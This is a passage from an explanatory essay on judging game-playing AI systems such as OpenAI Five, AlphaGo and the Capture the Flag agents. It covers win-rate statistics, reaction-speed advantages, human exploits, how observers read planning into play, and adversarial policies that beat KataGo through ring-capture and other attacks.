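The match against OG, taken alone, therefore does not rule out that OpenAI Five would lose three quarters of a longer series. Hardly anyone would believe that, and the bound is not a best guess. It is the most pessimistic figure that the result leaves reasonably open. More games raise it considerably:

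| Match or series | Games won by the program | Lower bound on its chance of winning a game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against OG, 2019 | 2 of 2 | 22% |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4 of 5 | 34% |
| AlphaGo Master against Ke Jie, 2017 | 3 of 3 | 37% |
| OpenAI Five against four professional teams, October 2018 to April 2019 | 12 of 12 | 78% |
| AlphaGo Master against professionals online, 2016–17 | 60 of 60 | 95% |

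These calculations assume that games are independent and equally likely to be won, which is only roughly true. The row with twelve wins combines different opponents, several versions of the program and varying rules for choosing heroes. It is still much better evidence than the OG match alone, which it includes. Given this record, OpenAI Five was very likely stronger than these teams under the restricted rules, at least in their first few meetings.

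The last qualification is important because people learn from their defeats. After the match, an interviewer asked OG's captain, N0tail, whether his team could win at least one of five more games. According to Irpan, who quotes the interview, he said that they certainly could, and that over 50 games they would start winning "very very reliably". N0tail thought the program had exploitable flaws in how it dealt with vision, meaning which parts of the map each team can see. He may have been too optimistic, but a 2–0 score against people who barely knew the program can't show that he was wrong about how people would do once they had time to work it out.

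### Speed, accuracy and information

The two video games reward speed and accuracy as well as strategy, whereas placing stones faster doesn't win a game of Go. The Capture the Flag research is the most careful at separating the effects of speed and accuracy from those of strategy.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested their FTW agents against 40 people with experience of first-person video games. After two practice games against scripted bots, each person played seven games in teams of two. The teams changed from game to game, and partners and opponents could be people or agents. The players did not know which of the others were agents, and they could not talk to each other. On maps that neither side had seen before, a team of two FTW agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a team of two people.

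That is a large margin for a five-minute game. But the human players were experienced, not professional, and they were not allowed to talk, which human teams normally rely on. The agents were also faster and more accurate. On average, they tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after it came into view, compared with 559 for people, and 80 per cent of their attempts hit, compared with 48 per cent for people. People had some advantages, including a sharper picture and finer control. They made 17 per cent of their tags at long range, compared with 0.5 per cent for the agents.

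To find out how much accuracy mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues made the agents miss more often, without retraining them, and tested them against medium-strength scripted bots. The agents won less often as their accuracy fell. At roughly human accuracy they still beat the bots more often than people did, but their average flag margin was similar to people's. Accuracy therefore explains a good part of the agents' dominance, though apparently not all of it. The test may have been slightly unfair to the agents, because they had learned their tactics while playing with good aim. It also doesn't show whether the agents would have beaten people at the reduced accuracy, since they played only bots.

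Slowing the agents down made less difference. Their win rate against the bots held steady until their average time to a successful tag passed 375 milliseconds, and the win rate dropped to 85 per cent at 448 milliseconds. People averaged 627 milliseconds, so even the slowed agents were quicker.

In a later, better-designed experiment, described in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), agents trained from the start with a delay of 267 milliseconds between an event and their seeing it, then played against people. Strong human players won 21 per cent of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12 per cent. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but they picked up, returned and captured more flags. Their advantage must have come largely from where they went and what they did with the flags, so reflexes cannot fully explain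 it. But good habits of movement, learned over hundreds of thousands of games, could produce the same advantage without any planning.

There is less evidence about OpenAI Five. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and the program receives four frames at a time and acts on them one step later. It therefore takes five to eight frames to respond to a surprise, which is 167 to 267 milliseconds, or 217 on average. Berner and colleagues compare this with a typical human reaction time of about 250 milliseconds, but note that this figure comes from controlled experiments and is probably too low for a real game of Dota 2. The Capture the Flag results support this, since people there took more than twice as long. The true gap between the program and people may therefore be much wider than 33 milliseconds.

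OpenAI Five also sees everything that its team can see at every step, including the exact health and position of each unit. A human player has to move the view around the map and click on things to get the same information. Berner and colleagues chose this arrangement because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because rendering every frame would have multiplied the computation needed for training. They did not think that it biased the comparison significantly. They may be right about the broad course of a game, but exact numbers could matter a lot in a close fight. For instance, they note that the program was very good at judging when a badly wounded hero could risk an attack, which is easier for a player that knows everyone's exact health. They report no experiment like the one with the delayed FTW agents, so it is hard to tell how much of the program's success came from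 its speed and information.

The same dispute arose over StarCraft II, a strategy game in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018. Many observers said the program won because it controlled its units faster and more accurately than any human could, although DeepMind had described its speed as similar to a human's. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, judges that the observers were mostly right, but that comparing the program's speed and accuracy with a human's is harder than it looks.

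### Open attempts to beat the programs

Games played only to find a program's weaknesses are better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar situations than public matches are, because the players can try anything and deliberately look for situations that its training left out. A professional in a public match wants to win and may not want to risk strange experiments.

In August 2017, OpenAI let players at The International try to beat its one-against-one bot in any way they could. OpenAI reported that they found three kinds of exploit in over 1,000 games. The first used creeps, the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy base. Players got the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as the creeps appeared, and led a growing crowd of them around the map until the bot's tower wore down and fell. In the second, players bought two cheap items that made them faster than the bot at the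 start, killed it once, and used the lead to kill it again. In the third, which only very skilled players could do, they hit the bot with several damaging spells in quick succession in the opening minutes.

Creep pulling is the most revealing of these, since it does not depend on fast or accurate play. A person who saw an opponent leading dozens of soldiers around would probably realise that something was wrong and try a different response. The bot had learned from games against itself, in which presumably neither side did this, and it had no good response. Irpan notes that the version at the event was older than the one that beat the best professionals, so the newest version might have done better. OpenAI thought it could fix the exploits by training on them, as it had with the magic wand. It also said that the five-player game would need a system that could handle strange situations it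 had never seen.

Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to play as a team, talking freely, against a fixed pair of FTW agents. The first map was complicated, and the agents had not trained on it. It stayed the same from game to game. After six hours, the testers could win consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and they coordinated their own captures to avoid them.

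The researchers then switched to a new random map for every game. The testers could no longer find a reliable way to win, and even after twelve hours of practice they won only 25 per cent of games and drew about 6 per cent. These percentages are rough, since they could come from as few as 16 games. Testers who faced the agents with delayed reactions won 30 per cent.

Jaderberg and colleagues present the 25 per cent as a sign that the agents are hard to exploit, which is fair for games on changing maps. On the fixed map, however, the agents kept using routes that their opponents had already learned to avoid, because their networks did not change between games. A human team that lost repeatedly in the same way would probably try something else. Changing the map made the testers' knowledge useless without making the agents any better at noticing that an opponent had worked out how they played.

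The largest test of this kind was the OpenAI Five Arena. From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone who registered could play with or against the program that had just beaten OG. OpenAI wanted to know how far people could exploit the program or reliably beat it. Berner and colleagues give much the same reason, saying that one win over the world champions does not prove a broad understanding of everything human players might try. OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams.

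This figure counts 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some of them straight after the choice of heroes. Leaving those out gives 4,075 wins and 42 losses, and

4,075 / (4,075 + 42) ≈ 0.990.

OpenAI Five won about 99.0 per cent of the games that people played to the end. Excluding the abandoned games lowers its win rate only slightly, and the lower figure is probably an underestimate, because people mostly give up when they are losing.

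The distribution of the losses is more informative than the average. Only 29 teams beat the program, and one of them did so ten times, as Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) also reported. The other 28 teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the first human win came after 459 games, and the players who beat the program were mostly in the highest rank. Teams with at least one win won 24 per cent of their games. That percentage is somewhat inflated, since a team had to win to be counted, but it is far above the 0.6 per cent for all teams together.

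ONE Esports reports that the team with ten wins won them in a row and by a consistent method, so luck is a poor explanation. Its players spread out, attacked buildings along separate paths and avoided the group fights in which OpenAI Five was strongest. They killed the program's creeps before these reached the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no creeps are nearby. They also used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to escape and to attack buildings. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the main building quickly once it was exposed, while OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

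If every team had a 1 per cent chance of winning each game, a run of ten wins would be practically impossible, so OpenAI Five's chance of winning against this team and this method must have been far below 99 per cent. Its average-case performance, against its usual opponents, was excellent, but its worst-case performance, against the most damaging opponent possible, was clearly much worse. The Arena results give only an upper bound on that worst-case performance.

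Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, took a more favourable view. He said in GamesBeat that the Arena had "the entire Internet trying to break it" and that players had shared the weaknesses they found, yet nobody had discovered the sort of easy exploit that works against bots with hand-written behaviour. The record supports him as long as the claim is limited to easy exploits. OpenAI Five does seem to have been harder to exploit than the one-against-one bot. Creep pulling had worked against that bot without any special skill, whereas the ten-win team's method took five coordinated players, and few others won more than once. Brockman also acknowledged that the scripted parts of the program were a weakness that more training would not remove, though he thought the program could still learn to deal with invisibility.

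The Arena is evidence against more serious exploits only to the extent that players searched for them thoroughly. It lasted a little over three days. The average player spent about two and a half hours on it, and most were far below professional level. They could not look inside the network or replay a promising position, so they had to play another game to test each new idea. People played for the equivalent of 10.7 years, including games with the program as a teammate, while OpenAI Five had trained for about 45,000 years. No one in the Arena used a program trained to find OpenAI Five's weaknesses, as researchers later did against Go programs. OpenAI switched OpenAI Five off on 22 April, the day after the Arena closed, before other teams had much time to copy the method that had won ten games.

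## How planning and teamwork were read from the play

People usually credited these programs with creativity, planning or teamwork because of something they had seen during play. Many of these observers were experts, and their reports count as evidence because experts notice things that match scores leave out. But such reports tend to mix an observation, such as that the heroes gave up gold to attack a tower, with an interpretation, such as that they were planning ahead, and the interpretation can be wrong even when the observation is right.

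### Move 37

The 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol was a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Go players call this a shoulder hit, and they learn to play it only on the third or fourth line. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team, recalls that shocked players thought the operator might have misplaced the stone. Marc Lanctot was watching at DeepMind's London office, where a colleague explaining the game paused in surprise. The group spent the next hour or two "discussing and rationalizing what AlphaGo's plan was or could be".

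AlphaGo won the game, and people soon agreed that the move showed creativity. Silver called it a clear example of computer creativity. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he says on DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Fan Hui calls the move "a moment of inspiration".

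Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. That estimate came from AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned to predict human moves, so the search started out heavily weighted against the move. The search overcame this weighting because the bonus it gives a move shrinks with every visit to that move. An untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.0001, and a favourite with a probability of 0.5 drops to the same value after 4,999 visits (0.5 / 5,000). If the favourite's continuations do not score much better, a long enough search will therefore try the unlikely move too.

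From then on, the evaluations matter more than the first guess. The value network had learned from games the program played against itself, so it could rate a position highly even if human players avoided it. When the positions after an unlikely move keep scoring well, the search returns to that move until it has the most visits. This process is enough to explain move 37 without assuming a sudden insight.

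The move may still have been creative. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, points out in the same exhibit that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, and that a move is truly creative only if it is also effective. Move 37 meets that standard, however AlphaGo found it. But the standard applies to moves in Go. A program with a good search and no creativity outside Go could find such a move about as easily as a program with broader abilities, so the move is hardly evidence of a general capacity. Calling it an insight also implies that AlphaGo understood why the move worked. Fan Hui was puzzled at first, but within about ten seconds he saw how the stone connected with the black stones already on the board. AlphaGo's search had scores for many continuations, but we can't tell from the move whether its networks also contained anything like Fan's reason.

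Selection is also a problem, because people picked move 37 out of a whole match after AlphaGo had won the game. If AlphaGo had lost, spectators might well remember the move as the mistake it first appeared to be. The figure of 1 in 10,000 measures only how unusual a move is. Google gives the same figure for Lee's winning move 78 in the fourth game, and a terrible move could easily have a lower one.

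Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because it does not depend on a single move. During 40 days of training, the program discovered the joseki (standard sequences of moves in the corners) that people had refined over centuries. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. Silver describes self-play as millions of small discoveries, in which the program tries variations and keeps what works. This is good evidence that self-play can produce new knowledge of Go. It also suggests that more of the creativity lies in the training than in what the program does during a game.

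### Gold, towers and the long horizon

In June 2018, OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning "can yield long-term planning" without fundamental advances. This surprised its researchers, who had generally believed that long games would need new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a task into subtasks.

OpenAI inferred planning and teamwork partly from the way the program played. The professional commentator Blitz rated it about average at last-hitting, which means striking the final blow on a creep to earn gold. But its priorities resembled those of professionals. The heroes passed up gold to attack towers as a group, which takes time but wins control of the map. They also repeatedly abandoned the lane that was safer for their own side in order to control the enemy's safe lane. Blitz said he had learned this strategy only after eight years of play, when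 a professional team told him about it.

The other ground was the long reward horizon used in training. Berner and colleagues define it as

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds, and γ is the discount factor, the number by which a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay. A reward one step away counts for γ, a reward two steps away for γ², and so on. The weights of all future steps add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − γ), and multiplying by T turns this number of steps into seconds. The final setting was γ = 1 − 1/6300, according to Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*. The horizon was therefore 6,300 steps of 0.133 seconds, or about 14 minutes. Later rewards still mattered a little, and one 28 minutes away counted for about 14 per cent. When OpenAI first wrote of long-term planning,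 γ was 0.9997, which gives a horizon of about seven and a half minutes.

A long horizon can make it worthwhile to give up gold for a tower. In OpenAI Five's training, destroying one of the outermost towers earned each hero 2.25 points, and each unit of gold earned 0.006. Suppose that a tower will fall in three minutes if the heroes group up now. With a horizon of 60 seconds, where training began, the tower's reward shrinks to 0.11 points, which is worth about 19 gold today. With the final horizon it is worth 1.82 points, or about 300 gold. (This leaves out the sharing of rewards and an adjustment for game time.)

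Berner and colleagues also tested the effect of the horizon directly by taking a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continuing its training with different horizons. Agents trained with longer horizons won more often against the original, up to the longest horizon tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes. The gains became smaller as the horizon grew, but rewards many minutes away had clearly shaped the policy.

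But a policy shaped by distant rewards need not represent the future when it acts. Raiman and colleagues explain that each training update traced the causes of an outcome back through only 16 steps of the network's activity, or 2.1 seconds. More distant rewards affected training through the network's value estimate, its prediction of the total discounted reward to come. If towers often fall after heroes gather, positions with gathered heroes get high estimates. Actions that lead to those positions then become more probable, and after enough games the actions before them do too. By the end of training, the network may send a hero to join the others simply because gathering led to rewards in similar situations.

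The trained network still produces a value estimate, but OpenAI Five does not use it to choose actions. The estimate is also a single number, whereas a planner would have to compare the likely results of gathering the heroes with those of continuing to collect gold. The network may make this comparison internally, but the horizon doesn't show that it does.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained their Capture the Flag agents with a discount factor of 0.99 at 15 steps a second, which gives a horizon of under seven seconds by the same formula. The agents still learned habits that win five-minute matches, partly because the evolving reward tables tied immediate rewards to eventual victory. A program's training horizon is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead it looks.

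The heroes may also have simply exchanged one immediate reward for another when they gave up gold for towers, because two-thirds of the reward for a tower arrived gradually as it lost health. OpenAI had taken grouping up as a sign of long-term thinking, but Berner and colleagues describe a similar habit as short-sighted. At one stage the five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane and fight whoever came, which brought more reward in the short term but left the resources of the other lanes uncollected. A spectator who saw five heroes moving together would have had trouble telling which description fitted.

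Rewards for towers cannot fully explain the coordinated attacks. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded the program only for winning or losing. It learned much more slowly and played weakly early in each game, but it coordinated its fights later and consistently beat a scripted bot. This makes it harder to credit the coordination to the designers' choice of rewards, but it doesn't show whether the program was planning or following a well-trained habit.

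Watching the play does not settle whether OpenAI Five plans to attack a tower or will "opportunistically deal the most damage possible in next few seconds", so Berner and colleagues looked for an answer in the network's internal state. Closer observation of the play can sometimes help too. For a while, OpenAI Five received no information about shrapnel zones, areas where projectiles rain down on enemies. Its heroes learned to walk out of these zones but not to avoid entering them, because they could detect only that their health was falling. Anyone who saw only the escapes might have thought that the program recognised the danger, but the heroes also walked into the zones, which showed that they were reacting to damage.

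### Five selfless players

Blitz had commentated on one of OpenAI Five's first matches and then played against it himself. He found its teamwork overwhelming and said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy".

Selflessness impresses people because human players have interests that can conflict with the team's, such as personal statistics or the pleasure of making the kill. The team spirit setting removed that conflict from OpenAI Five by making the heroes share their rewards. Suppose a hero leaves 100 gold uncollected so that a teammate can collect 200. Without sharing, the first hero's reward falls by 0.6 and the teammate's rises by 1.2. At the final setting of 1, each of the five heroes gains 0.12, including the one that gave up the gold. "Selfless" therefore accurately described the rewards, and the program could fit that description without caring about its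 teammates or even having any idea of them.

The reward-sharing setting's contribution to the teamwork is uncertain. Berner and colleagues compared several values of it early in training. The program learned fastest with no sharing at first, but a value of 0.5 soon did better. They expected full sharing to be best for a skilled team but did not test this.

Shared rewards explain why the heroes helped each other, but not how all five arrived at the same place at the same moment. They could do this partly because the five copies of the program controlling them received nearly identical inputs. The inputs differed only in such things as the terrain around each hero, its last action and its distance from other units, and the final version of the program reduced even these differences. After an early stage of processing, it gave every copy the highest value among the five for a quarter of the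 resulting numbers, so each copy could use some information specific to its teammates' situations. The copies could therefore often coordinate without having to work out or ask what their teammates had noticed and meant to do, as people on a team must.

The copies must still have responded to one another to some extent. Each had its own memory and chose its actions partly at random, and the heroes changed from one training game to the next, so no fixed routine would have worked. But Blitz had seen the copies play only with each other. They might have looked equally selfless to him whether they could adjust to any reasonable partner or could work only with copies of themselves.

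### Sorting behaviour by computer

Jaderberg and colleagues made their description of play depend less on an observer's judgment. They cut recorded Capture the Flag games into two-second clips and described each of the 30 steps in a clip by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the teammate was visible or an opponent was carrying the flag. A neural network compressed each clip into a shorter list of numbers, and a statistical procedure then sorted the clips into 32 clusters. Several clusters matched tactics that human players know, such as defending the home base, following a teammate, and "opponent base camping", in which an agent waits in the enemy base for the flag to reappear.

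With this method, nobody had to decide in advance which clips belonged together. But people still chose the 56 facts and named the clusters, and a name can suggest more than the data contain. Two agents that take the shortest route to the same flag may look as if one is following the other. A two-second clip records where the agents were and what happened, but not why they moved as they did.

The clusters are more informative when tracked through training. Base camping appeared early, when the agents' reward tables gave a large weight to picking up the enemy flag. Home defence became common again towards the end, as the penalty for enemy captures grew. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while the agents kept improving. If following measured cooperation, the agents would have become less cooperative as they got better at a team game.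 They may instead have found a better way to cooperate, such as splitting up, or following may never have had much to do with cooperation, and the clusters don't show which.

Jaderberg and colleagues also compared how often people and agents showed each kind of behaviour. The agent behaved most like people after 200,000 of its 450,000 training games. The final agent played better but less like people, so a spectator who judged teamwork by its resemblance to human teamwork might have preferred the weaker version.

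### Trusting the experts

Experts have earned some trust by predicting how the programs play. The two professional testers who worked out the Capture the Flag agents' preferred routes on one map learned to beat them there, so they cannot have misread the play completely.

Experts have also learned from the programs. Fan Hui said playing AlphaGo had made him a better player, and according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, his world ranking rose from 633 to around 300. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) describes how Ke Jie began his first game against AlphaGo in 2017 with a corner placement rare among people but favoured by the program. Dozens of professionals trained with OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot, and Blitz said everyone had adapted to its fast style. Experts would be unlikely to improve this way if the patterns they saw in the programs' play were imaginary.

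These successes show that experts can tell what a program does and how well it works without knowing how it chooses. The testers did not need to know whether the agents planned their routes, and fixed habits would have been easier to predict than plans. Ke Jie could borrow an opening without knowing how AlphaGo had arrived at it. Chess players learn from tables that list the best move in every simple endgame without attributing intentions to them.

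People are quick to see intention behind effective behaviour. During his match with Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov recognised one of the machine's moves as the logical choice of a good human player. *Some questions after move 37* (2016) recounts that he could not believe a computer was capable of it and accused IBM of having a person make the move behind the scenes. Others credited AlphaGo with creativity because no human would have played its move 37. If a move can count as a sign of a mind either because a strong human would play it or because no human would, nearly any strong move will count, so such moves are weak evidence of a mind.

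Lanctot's colleagues assumed that AlphaGo had a plan and began looking for it before they knew whether the move was good. The assumption was reasonable, because AlphaGo's search compares possible continuations of the game. People also describe OpenAI Five as planning, although it has no such search.

Inferring a plan from play usually works with human players. A professional team that gives up its safe lane almost certainly has a reason in mind, because people have few other ways of arriving at such a strategy. Even Blitz, with eight years of experience, needed someone to tell him about it. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day, and with that much practice a strategy can take hold just because it keeps winning. Blitz can judge from his experience of human teams whether the strategy is sound, but that experience is much less useful for judging whether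 the program had a reason for choosing it.

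## Opponents trained to beat superhuman Go programs

Watching a program win reveals little about the situations in which it would lose. People found some of those situations in Dota 2 by trying odd tactics against the program. In Go, researchers trained a second program to find them. They call this kind of program an adversarial policy, or adversary, because it learns to beat one particular opponent and need not play well in general. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, lost nearly all its games to an adversary that a novice can beat.

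### Exploitability

The exploitability of a fixed strategy is how much the best possible reply to it gains, compared with what perfect play would allow. If a game is fair, so that two perfect players would each win half the time, then

exploitability = (win rate of the best reply) − 0.5.

In rock-paper-scissors, with a draw counted as half a win, a player who always plays rock loses every round to paper, so the exploitability is 0.5, the maximum. If the player chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, paper wins half the rounds and draws a quarter, for an average score of 0.625. That is 0.125 above an even score of 0.5, so the exploitability is 0.125. A player who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of zero, because every reply averages 0.5.

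Go is fair in this sense if the players take each colour equally often. But it has about 10 to the power of 172 possible positions, too many for anyone to work out the best reply to KataGo. An opponent that does well against KataGo still sets a lower bound on its exploitability. If the opponent wins 97 per cent of their games, KataGo's exploitability must be at least 0.47.

That figure alone would not be very damning, because a perfect player would probably beat every existing program and person nearly all the time, so they would all score close to 0.5. Losses to a player that is weak or took little compute to train are more revealing. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much compute their adversary took to train. They also wanted it to lose to players whom KataGo would beat easily, since otherwise they might simply have built a stronger Go program.

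There were good reasons to expect the attempt to fail. Idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo had played some 57 million games against itself, which should have exposed any weakness that was easy to find. Professionals had also used it for practice and analysis since 2019, apparently without exploiting the flaws that the adversaries later found.

### Training against a frozen copy

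Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, which was not updated when it lost. The adversary could run this copy's network on any position and see the output, but it had no access to the network's weights. In a game, it could only place stones or pass.

The adversary has a network and a tree search much like KataGo's, but it was trained only on its own moves. Ordinary self-play trains a program on the moves of both sides, which here would have taught the adversary to play like KataGo. Its search also used KataGo's policy network, rather than its own, to choose KataGo's moves. The search therefore favored moves that work against KataGo's likely replies, even if a sensible opponent would refute them at once.

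An adversary that starts with random moves would lose almost every game to a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues first trained theirs against an early, weak version of KataGo without search. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary was winning often enough. Once the adversary could beat the newest version, they raised KataGo's search in steps, from one visit per move to 131,072.

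### The passing trick

The first adversary wins by exploiting how computers score the game. It secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and drops a few stray stones there. Then it passes. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes too, and the game ends. Human players would remove the stray stones, and KataGo would win. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo gets no points for any empty area those stones touch, so the adversary wins with its corner.

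This adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's computing power. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent and predicted a win by 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

Some Go players objected that this was not a real exploit, since it works only under computer rules. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, reply that KataGo had trained under these rules more than any others and had no built-in notion of how people play. They are right that KataGo failed at the game it had trained for. But the failure had more to do with scoring than with what Go players call strategy, and it was shallow. The trick stopped working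 once KataGo searched 32 visits per move, and a hand-written rule against passing too early defeated it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with that rule in place, and it found a much more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

The second adversary wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. It starts with a small group, which KataGo surrounds with stones that link up into a closed ring. Meanwhile the adversary builds a loose wall around the outside of the ring, then fills the ring's liberties. When it fills the last one, KataGo loses the whole ring and its lead. KataGo could easily have saved the ring, for instance by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

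In one typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary began to surround KataGo's ring of stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. Across many games, the estimate usually stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed one move before the adversary captured the ring.

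The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than any person. It won 82 per cent at a million visits and 72 per cent at ten million, though these figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. The adversary used 600 visits per move. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and a version with roughly half as much training won 94 per cent at 4,096 visits.

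Strange play alone does not explain these results. Wang and colleagues also wrote simple programs that played at random, kept to the edge of the board or mirrored KataGo's moves. None did well once KataGo used even four visits per move.

### Better than KataGo and worse than a novice

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Game theorists call this relation non-transitive.

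Rating systems assume that this does not happen. In the Elo system, which chess and Go players use, a player who is d points ahead of an opponent should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A program can have a long record of wins against a superhuman opponent with very little skill at Go. The adversary's wins come from one specific weakness in KataGo, so the Elo formula, which relates win rates to rating differences, overestimates its strength. Under the formula, a win rate of 97 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with only 512 visits, when the best human player had 3,845. By this calculation, the adversary would have a rating of at least 5,100 and would lose to the best human player about once in 1,400 games.

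People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the server. He also beat the bot after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start, although a professional given nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent.

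Pelrine beat another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits, and other players have used the attack against several more. The adversary, which had trained only on KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, a third superhuman program. A novice would normally expect to win none. Other programs therefore share KataGo's weakness, and the attack is a general strategy rather than a fixed sequence of moves that confuses one network.

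### Why rings cause trouble

KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network may count the liberties of a ring-shaped group more than once. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board exchanges information only with nearby points, and information from further away has to pass through many layers. A simple way to count a group's liberties would be for each stone to add its own to a running total and pass the total to the next stone. This gives the right answer for a group shaped like a chain or a tree, but in a ring the total comes back to where it started, and the network may add the same liberties again. A ring with five liberties could then register as having ten or fifteen, and look very safe.

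A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Training did little to encourage it, because the simple method is almost always good enough. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand.

Wu set out this account in reply to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post from early 2023. The post's author doubted that the account could be the whole story, because KataGo handles other problems with surrounded groups correctly. Wu answered that those problems contain no large ring. When he edited positions to break the ring but leave the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared in many cases. This is good evidence that the ring itself matters, but weaker evidence for double counting. Wu said he was more than 70 per cent confident of the general idea.

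Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the problem inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. One position in each pair contained a complete ring and the other did not, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same in both. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels (sets of values covering the whole board) responded very differently to the two positions. The same channels also differed between the original network and a later one that had trained on ring positions. The channels showed nothing unusual when the ring was already broken and the researchers moved a stone that didn't affect it.

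These channels are evidently related to rings. But the researchers only compared activity and did not change it to see whether KataGo would then evaluate the position correctly, so the channels may reflect the error rather than cause it. The two networks had already begun to differ at around layer 21, which also suggests that the error starts earlier.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's weakness against rings does not seem to come only from having seen too few of them, because training on ring positions did not remove it. Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included games that start from such positions, at first 0.08 per cent of all games and later a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original adversary was winning almost no games against the new networks. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by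 capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained an adversary that beat KataGo's December 2023 network with a new variety of ring, and another that exploited an entirely different weakness, in what they call the gift attack. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one in return. Go's rule against recreating an earlier whole-board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives.

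KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. But Wu found that the network's predictions did not change when he changed the version of the rule, as he explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research. The same shape is common in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the rule doesn't matter. Wu's best guess is that the network learned that the shape is harmless but did not learn the exception. The gift attack is much less effective once KataGo's search exceeds about a thousand visits per move.

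In February 2024 KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. Three months later, the ring adversary's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring and won 75 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. Training it from an existing adversary took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

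The second defence was an arms race. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the current adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. With at least 16 visits per move, each version of KataGo usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the adversary from the ninth round, which no version of KataGo had trained against, still won 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits per move.

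Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh adversary, not used in the earlier rounds, with 5 per cent of the computing power used to train its opponent. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defence therefore gave some protection, though it slightly weakened the program's ordinary play. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. The researchers think a much larger collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, if someone finds a way to produce them with less computing power.

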